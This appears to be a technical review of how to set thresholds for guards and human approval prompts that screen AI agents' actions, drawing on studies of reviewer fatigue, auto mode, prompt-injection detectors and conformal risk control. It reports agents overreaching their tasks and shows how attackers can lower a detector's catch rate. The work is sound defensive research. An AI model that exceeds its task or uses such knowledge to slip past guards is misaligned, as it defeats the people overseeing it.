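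*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions didn't get smaller, but their quality may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which ones to trust. The study doesn't report how many defects the reviewers missed, so it can't distinguish fatigue from justified trust.

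### People also approve things they have read

Inattention is only one reason people approve actions that go too far. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

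One group of participants had to approve every action. In another group, a model allowed eight of the harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far.

| Condition | Prompts | Needless prompts | Overreach blocked | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 18 | 11 | 59.6% | about 8 seconds |
| Model filters the actions | 10 | 3 | 53.9% | about 12 seconds |

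Removing most of the needless prompts gave participants more time for each decision, but they did not block more of the agent's overreach. The session was probably too short for much fatigue to develop. Participants also seem to have approved some actions because they liked them. Of those asked to review every action, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

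A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Reducing the number of prompts won't prevent approvals like these, because the person thinks the action is acceptable even though it falls outside the task as defined.

The base rate in Yan's test was also 39%, so participants had good reason to read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, used equal numbers of benign and malicious requests. It warns that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare and recommends that future studies vary the violation rate. An approval screen that works well in an evenly split test may work much less well in ordinary use.

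### A planted command in a long session

Anthropic's August 2026 study is the most direct test of whether people notice a rare dangerous command among routine prompts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

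The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught a command, which is enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have caught 943, only six more than auto mode alone. If auto mode had instead sent its 937 alarms to the testers for a final decision, and the testers had treated them like any other prompt, they would have stopped only 137. People would probably pay more attention to a prompt that a guard had marked as suspicious, but the study didn't test that.

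Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length. This fits alarm fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the position wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

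The decline during the session also accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept catching 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Many testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts, failed to recognize the danger, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

With 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% is about 12% to 16%. But the guard's developer commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made the guard the default. The testers also weren't working in their own code, so a bad approval put nothing of theirs at risk. Developers protecting a real database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and one dangerous command per session is probably more than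 most developers see.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected or how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study. Without those rates, readers can compare the two TPRs but not the operating points. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a classifier. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined earlier came from errors about what the user had authorized, which an attentive user would know. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

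The study is therefore good evidence that people clicking through routine prompts miss most of the obvious dangers, at least when they have nothing at stake themselves. It is much weaker evidence about how a careful engineer would review a change to a production system. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and says that a rate this high suggests many of them are clicking reflexively. But a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. Three very different reviewers could each approve 97%:

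| Reviewer | Harmful actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful action | 10 | 290 |
| Catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | 1.4 | 298.6 |
| Rejects 3% of prompts at random | 0.3 | 299.7 |

The careful reviewer in the first row might reject the 290 harmless actions because they are clumsy ways to do the task or because the user has changed their mind. The approval rate can't distinguish the three reviewers, because harmful actions make up so little of the total. For the rate to prove that harmful actions were getting through, more than 3% of prompts would have to be harmful.

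The rise from 93% in March to 97% in August is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting, or the mix of users may have changed.

Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts with the 39% rate for plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before starting. The contrast shows that users don't approve everything. But a user can reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, and plans probably give users much more to object to than single commands do. The planted commands are better evidence of inattention, because everyone who approved one made an error.

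### When users turn the checks off

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can run any other command. If these are percentages of all active users, about 48% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited shell access, but if they are percentages of only those with a rule, the figure is about 24%. Anthropic doesn't say which it means.

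62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behavior at OpenAI. Some users switched Codex to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, and a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

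Turning off the checks can let agents damage files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of such damage and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear. Some reports involved both. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they don't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. Measuring that would also require knowing how many sessions with automatic approval ended without damage.

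A guard catches nothing in a session where the user has turned it off. If harmful actions are equally common with and without the guard, its effective TPR is

effective TPR = TPR × share of use in which the guard stays on.

For example, a guard with a TPR of 83% that users keep on for 75% of use has an effective TPR of about 62%. Suppose its developer makes it stricter and raises the TPR to 95%, but the extra false blocks lead users to keep it on for only 60% of use. The effective TPR falls to 57%, but tests on harmful actions that always run the guard would show only the improvement.

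The share of use should be the share of harmful actions that occur while the guard is on. If people turn the guard off for their riskiest work, so that the quarter of sessions without it contains 40% of the harmful actions, the original guard's effective TPR is about 50%. If they turn it off mainly for throwaway experiments, the effective TPR is higher than 62%. The 25% of Claude Code sessions that started with checks bypassed is also not an estimate of the share of users who would turn off auto mode, because most of these habits formed when manual approval was still the default, and auto mode interrupts people much less.

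Auto mode also prevents some of these escapes by suspending allow rules that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, so the commands those rules would have allowed still reach the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The grading model scored severity from 0 (fully reversible and in the user's own workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), and a score of at least 7 counted as serious. A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The gap between the two modes held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

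Unlike the planted commands, these sessions involved real work and consequences. But the safety pipeline that flagged them may treat manual and auto mode differently. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 2,600 auto mode sessions because it also picks up attempts that the classifier blocked, the share is 2.4%. These match the published percentages, even though the two modes are equally harmful in this example.

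Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. One of the Gusto engineers Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse. Auto mode sessions may also run longer and contain more actions that could go wrong, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

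Randomly assigning users to a mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions would avoid both problems, but the sample would have to be very large. If the pipeline flagged 1% of sessions in each mode and missed no serious harm, Anthropic's percentages would imply that serious harm occurred in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.024% of auto mode sessions. The test would need about 45,000 sessions per mode to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

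## How to choose an operating threshold

To choose a threshold, a team has to decide how many false blocks it would accept to avoid one miss. If the team can put a number on the harm from each kind of error, it can calculate the threshold. Otherwise it can limit something easier to measure, such as the number of alarms a day, and use the lowest threshold that keeps the guard within the limit.

### When blocking costs less than allowing

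Suppose a proposed action has a probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false block and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the action is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false block wastes one minute and a missed harmful action takes 1,000 minutes to repair, the team should block any action with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That includes actions that are 99.8% likely to be harmless, so most of the team's blocks can be false even when the threshold minimizes the expected time lost.

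The probability p combines the base rate with the evidence from the guard's score. In odds form, p / (1 − p) equals π / (1 − π) times the likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more common that particular score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. Substituting this into the rule gives an equivalent test. The team should block when

likelihood ratio > (1 − π) / π × C_FP / C_FN.

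With the costs above, the likelihood ratio has to exceed about 1 at a base rate of 0.1% and about 10 at 0.01%, so the evidence has to be stronger when harmful actions are rarer. The likelihood ratio at a threshold is the slope of the ROC curve there, so the best operating point is where the slope equals this minimum. As harmful actions become rarer, that point moves down the curve to the left.

A team can compare a guard's score with C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 2% of the actions with a score of 0.02 are harmful. Many guards' scores are not calibrated. A guard trained on data in which half the actions are harmful learns probabilities for that mix. If it gives an action a score of 0.9, the odds of harm are 9 to 1 in the training data but only 9 to 999 at a base rate of 0.1%, which is a probability of 0.9%. If a miss is 50 times as bad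 as a false block, the team should block only above 2%, so it should allow this action, but it would block it if it treated 0.9 as the probability of harm.

Deliberate choices in training can also distort scores. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a phone's screen. The guard's training gives harmful examples extra weight because unsafe actions are rare. A weight of 10, for instance, would raise the score of an action with a 1% chance of being harmful to about 9%. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold from separate labeled data instead of treating the score as a probability.

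Checking calibration is hard at the low probabilities that matter here. A team would have to review about 10,000 actions with a score near 0.001 to find ten harmful ones. It can avoid the problem by measuring the guard's error rates at several thresholds and choosing the threshold with the lowest average cost per action:

π × FNR × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP.

This formula doesn't need calibrated scores, and it also works for guards that answer only yes or no.

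### One stage of auto mode or two

Auto mode's two stages are a real example of this choice. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone has an FPR of 8.5% and an FNR of 6.6%, while both stages together have an FPR of 0.4% and an FNR of 17%. Per 100,000 judged actions, at a base rate of 0.1%, that gives:

| Guard | Harmful actions caught | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Both stages | 83 | 400 |
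| First stage alone | 93 | 8,490 |

Using the first stage alone would catch about ten more harmful actions and add about 8,090 false blocks. It is therefore cheaper only if one miss costs more than about 780 false blocks. For other base rates, the formula for average cost gives

C_FN / C_FP > (0.085 − 0.004) / (0.17 − 0.066) × (1 − π) / π ≈ 0.78 × (1 − π) / π.

At a base rate of 0.01%, a miss would have to cost more than about 7,800 false blocks.

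The figure is so high because the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage allows are nearly as safe as any others. This happens to 10.4% of harmful actions and 8.1% of harmless ones, so at a base rate of 0.1%, about 0.13% of the actions released this way are harmful.

The same method shows that, at a base rate of 0.1%, using both stages of auto mode is better than using no guard if a miss is more than about 5 times as bad as a false block. If a miss is between 5 and 780 times as bad, using both stages is the best of the three options.

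Both FNRs come from the same 52 overeager actions, so the 10.4-point difference between them is only five or six actions. A 95% interval for five out of 52 is about 4% to 21%, so at a base rate of 0.1%, the break-even point could be from about 390 to 1,900 false blocks. This estimate may also be too low, because Anthropic tuned the first stage on these actions and its advantage could shrink on new ones.

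The real break-even point is higher than 780, because each false block does more harm when the FPR is higher. With an FPR of 8.5%, a session with 100 judged calls would have eight or nine false blocks. Even if the errors were independent, about 5% of such sessions would have three in a row, which is enough to make auto mode prompt the user. More users might also turn the guard off. The figure of 780 leaves out these effects because it assumes that each false block does the same harm however many there are, which favors using the first stage alone. If each one only delayed the agent by 10 seconds, 780 of them would take just over two hours, and deleting a production database would do far more harm than that.

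### Limits for teams that can't estimate costs

Many teams can't estimate how much harm a miss would do. They can instead set the highest FPR they will tolerate and choose the threshold that maximizes TPR within that limit. This is called the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved that flagging the actions with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest TPR at a given FPR. The approach requires no estimate of the harm from errors or of the base rate.

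Any limit on the FPR implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false block. With a limit of 1%, a team would run both stages of auto mode, and with a limit of 10% it would run the first stage alone. If the base rate is 0.1%, a team that chooses the 1% limit is acting as if a miss were less than 780 times as bad as a false block. Calculating this figure is a useful check on a limit that someone chose because it was a round number.

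A team that sends alarms to people can start from the time they have. Suppose reviewers have four hours a day for alarms and can examine 12 an hour, the rate Erbacher gives for security analysts. They can read 48 alarms a day. If the team's agents make 20,000 judged calls a day and the base rate is 0.1%, about 20 calls are harmful. A guard with a TPR of 80% would flag 16 of them, which leaves room for 32 false alarms:

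permitted FPR = (48 − 16) / 19,980 ≈ 0.16%.

The number of alarms varies from day to day, though. The average has to be about 38 to keep the count within 48 on 95% of days, even if the alarms are independent. That leaves room for an average of 22 false alarms a day, an FPR of 0.11%. A guard with auto mode's error rates would raise about 97 alarms a day, which would take eight hours to review.

An alarm budget is easy to apply because a team can choose the threshold by counting how many actions score above it on a typical day. But the budget doesn't limit misses. If the agents' workload doubles and the review time doesn't, the threshold has to rise, and the guard will catch a smaller share of harmful actions.

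### A fixed loss of completed tasks

The limit can also apply to how much of the agent's work is lost to false alarms. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's open-source set of guards for AI agents, used this approach to compare detectors of planted instructions. One of the guards, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that scans user messages and tool outputs for known kinds of attack text. For each detector, the researchers found the threshold at which false alarms reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by 3%, then compared how many attacks the detectors stopped.

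Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the documentation for the larger version of the classifier, gives the results as the share of attacks prevented:

| Detector | Attacks prevented at a 3% utility loss |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, 86 million parameters | 81.2% |
| PromptGuard 2, 22 million parameters | 78.4% |
| PromptGuard 1 | 67.6% |
| ProtectAI | 22.2% |
| Deepset | 13.5% |
| LLM Warden | 12.9% |

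Comparing detectors at thresholds where each loses the user the same share of completed tasks is fairer than running each at its default threshold. The results can also differ from those for TPR at a fixed FPR. On Meta's private set of prompts, PromptGuard 1 caught 21.2% of attacks at a 1% FPR and the larger PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5%. On AgentDojo, at an equal loss of completed tasks, the gap was smaller, 67.6% to 81.2%.

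Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ten models instead of running live agents, and counted a completed task as lost if the detector flagged anything in the run. Since they describe a fall in utility from 47.7% to 47.0% as a loss of 1.5%, the 3% is probably also relative. If so, it is the share of successful harmless runs with at least one false alarm, and the measure is a TPR at a 3% FPR in which each run counts once. A live agent might recover from some of these alarms and lose fewer tasks. They also counted an attack as prevented if the detector flagged anything in the run, even after the harmful action, so the attack figures may be too favorable.

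The published rates are consistent with 463 of 970 tasks being completed without a guard, so the 3% limit corresponds to about 14 of those runs. A few unusual tasks could therefore shift a detector's threshold noticeably.

LlamaFirewall also includes AlignmentCheck, an experimental guard in which a large language model compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's goal. In the same kind of replay, the two guards had these results:

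| Guard | Attack success | Tasks completed | Share of completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% | – |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% | 9.7% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% | 10.6% |

A team with a 3% limit could use only PromptGuard 2, although both guards together stop about 90% of attacks. To decide whether the limit is sensible, the team should compare the extra attacks AlignmentCheck prevents with the extra task completions it loses. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, PromptGuard 2 loses about 70 task completions for each attack it prevents. Adding AlignmentCheck loses about 750 for each additional attack prevented. The average for the pair is about 320, so using the average would understate the loss from adding AlignmentCheck.

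### Thresholds that depend on the damage

A single threshold treats every miss as equally costly, but an unwanted edit is much easier to repair than a deleted database. If a false block costs one minute, the cost rule gives very different thresholds for different actions:

| Result of a miss | Cost of the miss | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted edit, undone with version control | 5 minutes | 17% |
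| Deleted branch, restored from a colleague's copy | 2 hours | 0.8% |
| Deleted production data without a backup | 1,000 hours | 0.002% |

The last threshold is below every base rate considered so far, so the team would block every action of that kind unless the guard provided strong evidence that it was harmless.

Auto mode roughly follows this rule by exempting edits to project files, which Anthropic justifies by noting that users can review those edits through version control. But restoring a file doesn't undo the effects the edit has already had, so a team should classify actions by the damage they could do in its own setup.

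Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense*, the documentation for a commercial guard, describes a detector that flags a tool call only if it is dangerous and nothing in the trusted messages justifies it. The detector covers data leaks, expanded access and the destruction of systems. If a user asks about an order, the detector ignores a call that loads an unrelated visual theme but flags one that exports customer records to an outside address. This avoids false alarms about harmless actions the user didn't request, but the detector will miss any serious harm outside those three categories.

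Making an action reversible also raises its blocking threshold. Fokou's Parallax saves the system's state before a destructive action so that it can restore that state later. If a saved copy cuts the time lost to a wrongly deleted branch from two hours to five minutes, the threshold rises from 0.8% to 17%, and the guard can allow many more legitimate deletions. Saved copies don't help with a leaked password, because nobody can take it back from the person who received it.

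The parts of a single tool call can also need different thresholds. When an agent writes an email, text from a web page may legitimately appear in the body but should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets separate thresholds for different kinds of fields, such as targets (including recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content. In the paper's tests, target fields made up about 12% of all fields. If a guard limits harmful changes to 1% of all fields, up to 8% of the target fields could be compromised, because all the harmful changes might be in target fields.

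### Blocking, asking or logging

Besides allowing or blocking an action, a guard can ask a person, or it can allow the action and log it for later review.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often the person rejects a harmful action. Let a be the cost of one prompt and r the share of harmful actions that the person rejects. The expected cost of asking is a + p × (1 − r) × C_FN, if we assume that the person approves every harmless action. Suppose a prompt costs half a minute, a false block costs 5 minutes and a miss costs 1,000 minutes. The cheapest choice then depends on p as follows:

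| Harmful actions the person rejects | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 4.3% | above 4.3% |
| 13.6% | below 0.37% | 0.37% to 0.52% | above 0.52% |
| 5% | below 0.5% | never | above 0.5% |

If the reviewer is careful, asking is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities. That range almost disappears if the reviewer rejects only 13.6% of harmful actions, the average among Anthropic's testers. If the reviewer rejects 5%, roughly the testers' rate late in a session, asking is never the best choice. The losses assumed here are invented, but for any losses there is a level of reviewer attention below which a team should stop asking and either block or allow.

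Because r may fall as prompts become more frequent, the team should measure it at the number of prompts it actually plans to send.

Logging lets the action go ahead, so it suits actions that somebody can undo after reading the log, such as adding a calendar entry but not making a bank transfer. A log can also reduce the harm from a miss if it leads someone to restore a deleted file before anyone needs it.

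Some guards use another model to choose how to respond to a flagged action. In CORA, actions that score above the threshold go to a model that recommends stopping the task, asking the user to confirm, or having the agent reconsider. Feng and colleagues want to avoid a fixed rule such as stopping every payment. Reconsidering takes none of the user's attention, so it is a good response when the agent has merely misread the screen.

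### Why a threshold goes out of date

A threshold is right only for the actions and costs it was chosen for. New tools bring new kinds of harmless actions, which can raise the FPR. Suppose a guard has an FPR of 0.1%, and the team then lets its agents issue refunds. If refunds make up 5% of calls and the guard wrongly flags 10% of them, its overall FPR rises to about 0.6%.

New users can change the base rate without changing either error rate. If a team that works on production databases starts using the guard, harmful actions may become more common, and the best threshold would be lower. A new version of the agent may make fewer mistakes, which would change the base rate, and may word its commands differently, which could change the error rates. Updating the guard's own model affects its error rates in the same way as replacing the guard.

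Attackers can lower the TPR by learning what the guard misses. Rahman and colleagues tested a detector that relied largely on finding the attacker's text copied into a tool call. When they removed the exact text, AUROC for one version of the detector fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than random guessing. With the old threshold, harmful changes reached an average of 4.8% of target fields and 60% in the worst case, while the limit was 2%.

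Teams are much more likely to notice a rise in the FPR than a fall in the TPR. If agents make 20,000 judged calls a day and the FPR doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, false alarms rise from about 20 a day to about 40, which a reviewer will notice. At a base rate of 0.01%, agents take only about two harmful actions a day. If the TPR falls from 80% to 40%, the guard catches about one fewer a day, which could just as easily be because fewer people are attacking. To detect a fall in the TPR, the team has to keep testing the guard with new attacks.

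### Measuring the error rate again

The FPR is fairly easy to remeasure because harmless actions are plentiful. A team can score a recent week's actions, review the highest-scoring ones and adjust the threshold. Ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless calls give an FPR of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%, so a small change from one week to the next isn't a good reason to move the threshold.

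The review keeps correct alarms from being counted as false. Otherwise, they would use up the limit on false alarms, and the team would set the threshold too high and miss harmful actions. An attacker could get the team to keep raising the threshold by making many suspicious requests that reviewers don't label.

A trial run without enforcement lets a team measure the FPR before the guard can interrupt anyone. Lakera recommends starting in Detect mode, which logs alarms but blocks nothing. The team then adjusts the policy and thresholds to its own traffic and switches to Enforce mode once it is satisfied with the alarms.

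Lakera says its customers typically have an FPR below 0.5% after this process. This is a vendor's claim, and the documentation doesn't specify which calls the rate covers. Even an FPR of 0.5% may be too high, since at 20,000 judged calls a day it would produce 100 false alarms, twice as many as the reviewers in the earlier example could read.

A trial run in Detect mode also can't show how the agent responds to a block, because the agent continues after each flagged action. If the agent would retry the same action in Enforce mode, the trial underestimates the number of false blocks. A team can learn how the agent responds by enforcing the guard for a few users first. During the trial, the team should keep its existing protections, because the guard won't block harmful actions in Detect mode.

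### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that keeps an expected error below a set limit, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Several groups applied it to agent guards in 2026.

The team first collects n labeled examples and defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each. In Feng and colleagues' version, the loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the guard allows it, and 0 otherwise. Allowing more actions can only increase the total loss. For a limit α, the method chooses the most permissive threshold at which

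(total loss on the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen action as the worst possible case. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the guard may allow at most nine harmful actions. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold meets a 1% limit, because the left side can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1).

The guarantee requires the examples and the next action to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If they are, the chance that the next action is harmful and gets through is at most α on average.

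With a 1% limit, Feng and colleagues' formula keeps the harmful actions that run to at most 1% of all proposed actions, including those that the guard stops. If the guard allows only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions that run could be harmful. The limit is therefore weaker than Feng and colleagues' description of it, which is that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful.

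Low base rates create a bigger problem because they can make a guarantee true but useless. If only 0.1% of proposed actions are harmful, a guard that allows everything already meets a 1% limit on the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and allowed.

Rahman and colleagues recognize this and describe the alternative of calibrating on attacked cases alone. The limit then applies to the share of attacks that get through, so it doesn't become easier to meet when attacks are rare. But n now counts only attacks. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, for example, couldn't support a limit below 1 / 53, or about 1.9%, on the share of harmful actions that get through.

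Rahman and colleagues had this shortage, with between 0 and 22 credential fields for calibration, depending on the model and the random split. They had to pool credentials with targets and commands to reach a 1% limit, so the guarantee covers the pool as a whole, not credentials alone.

A limit on false alarms is much easier to guarantee, because harmless examples are plentiful. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the limit to a whole sequence of outputs instead of a single step. Its monitor checks each step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. A safe sequence counts as one false alarm if any step triggers an alarm.

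A team could choose an action guard's threshold by limiting the share of harmless sessions that have a false block. With 999 harmless sessions and a limit of 5%, the team would choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 49 of them have a false block. This method doesn't require the calls within a session to be independent, so it avoids the main weakness of calculating session rates from a false positive rate per call.

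This guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration data. With 49 alarms in one set of 999 sessions, the true rate could easily be 4% or 6%. Schirmer and colleagues also use a stricter version that keeps the true rate below the limit with a chosen probability. For 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow about 38 sessions with an alarm instead of 49.

They tested both versions on step-by-step solutions to math problems and on harmful chat conversations, but not on tool calls. The false alarm rates stayed within the limits. The monitor caught more bad sequences when the scores were better. In one math test with a false alarm rate near 30%, it caught over 90% of incorrect solutions using a specialized scoring model, but only about 50% using the original model's own confidence.

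*ConfGuard* (2026) applies a similar limit to agents that predict when machines need maintenance. It sets the threshold from scores on clean data, so that unusual readings from a machine nearing the end of its life don't cause more false alarms than the limit allows. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) extends the method to complete agent runs. It requires the runs to be exchangeable, but each step may depend on what happened earlier in the same run.

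### What a guarantee costs

Ordinary changes in use can break exchangeability. Rahman and colleagues use a standard result to show how far the expected loss can then exceed the limit. If 5% of actions come from a new tool and the rest are unchanged, an expected loss limited to 1% can rise to as much as 6%. The team can use this result only if it knows how much has changed, and attackers won't disclose how much they have changed their behavior.

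Feng and colleagues correct for some differences between the calibration examples and current use by weighting the examples. If a banking app accounts for 5% of the examples but 20% of current use, each banking example gets a weight of four. This corrects the mix of apps but can't account for a new kind of attack inside the banking app.

Recalibrating on new labeled data restores the guaranteed limit on missed harmful actions, but the guard may then block many harmless ones if its scores separate the two poorly. After the attackers' exact text disappeared, Rahman and colleagues recalibrated their thresholds and reduced harmful changes to 0.04% of target fields. However, the detector could hardly distinguish attacks any more, so the guard had to block or replace 84% of the harmless fields.

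Even in less extreme conditions, the guard often interfered with legitimate work. The table shows averages over replayed runs of six models, where the other guard is a simplified version of an existing method called PACT:

| Guard | Attack success | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Tasks completed if the guard restores trusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0% | 35.1% |
| PACT-inspired threshold | 2.1% | 6.6% | 32.3% |
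| Conformal thresholds by kind of field | 0% | 30.6% | 25.2% |

When the guard rejected flagged calls instead of restoring trusted values, the conformal version completed only 9.9% of tasks and the PACT-inspired version 27.2%. The agents couldn't respond to the guard in these replays, so a live test might give different results.

The benefit also came more from setting a separate threshold for each kind of field than from the conformal method. In eight tests with new attacks or models, fixed thresholds for each kind of field stayed within the 2% limit every time, as did the conformal ones. But when the researchers recalibrated on the new data, the conformal method met the limit 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the fixed thresholds. A team with few labeled attacks could get much of the benefit by setting stricter thresholds for recipients, credentials and commands.

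Another approach drops the exchangeability assumption and adjusts the guard as results come in. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which limits average risk over the long run without assumptions about how the data arise. The guard becomes stricter after harm and more permissive when nothing goes wrong. It therefore needs feedback on which allowed actions were harmful, but people may not notice a data leak until long after it happens. Limiting the long-run average also gives little protection when a single mistake can delete a production database, because the guard becomes stricter only after the damage.
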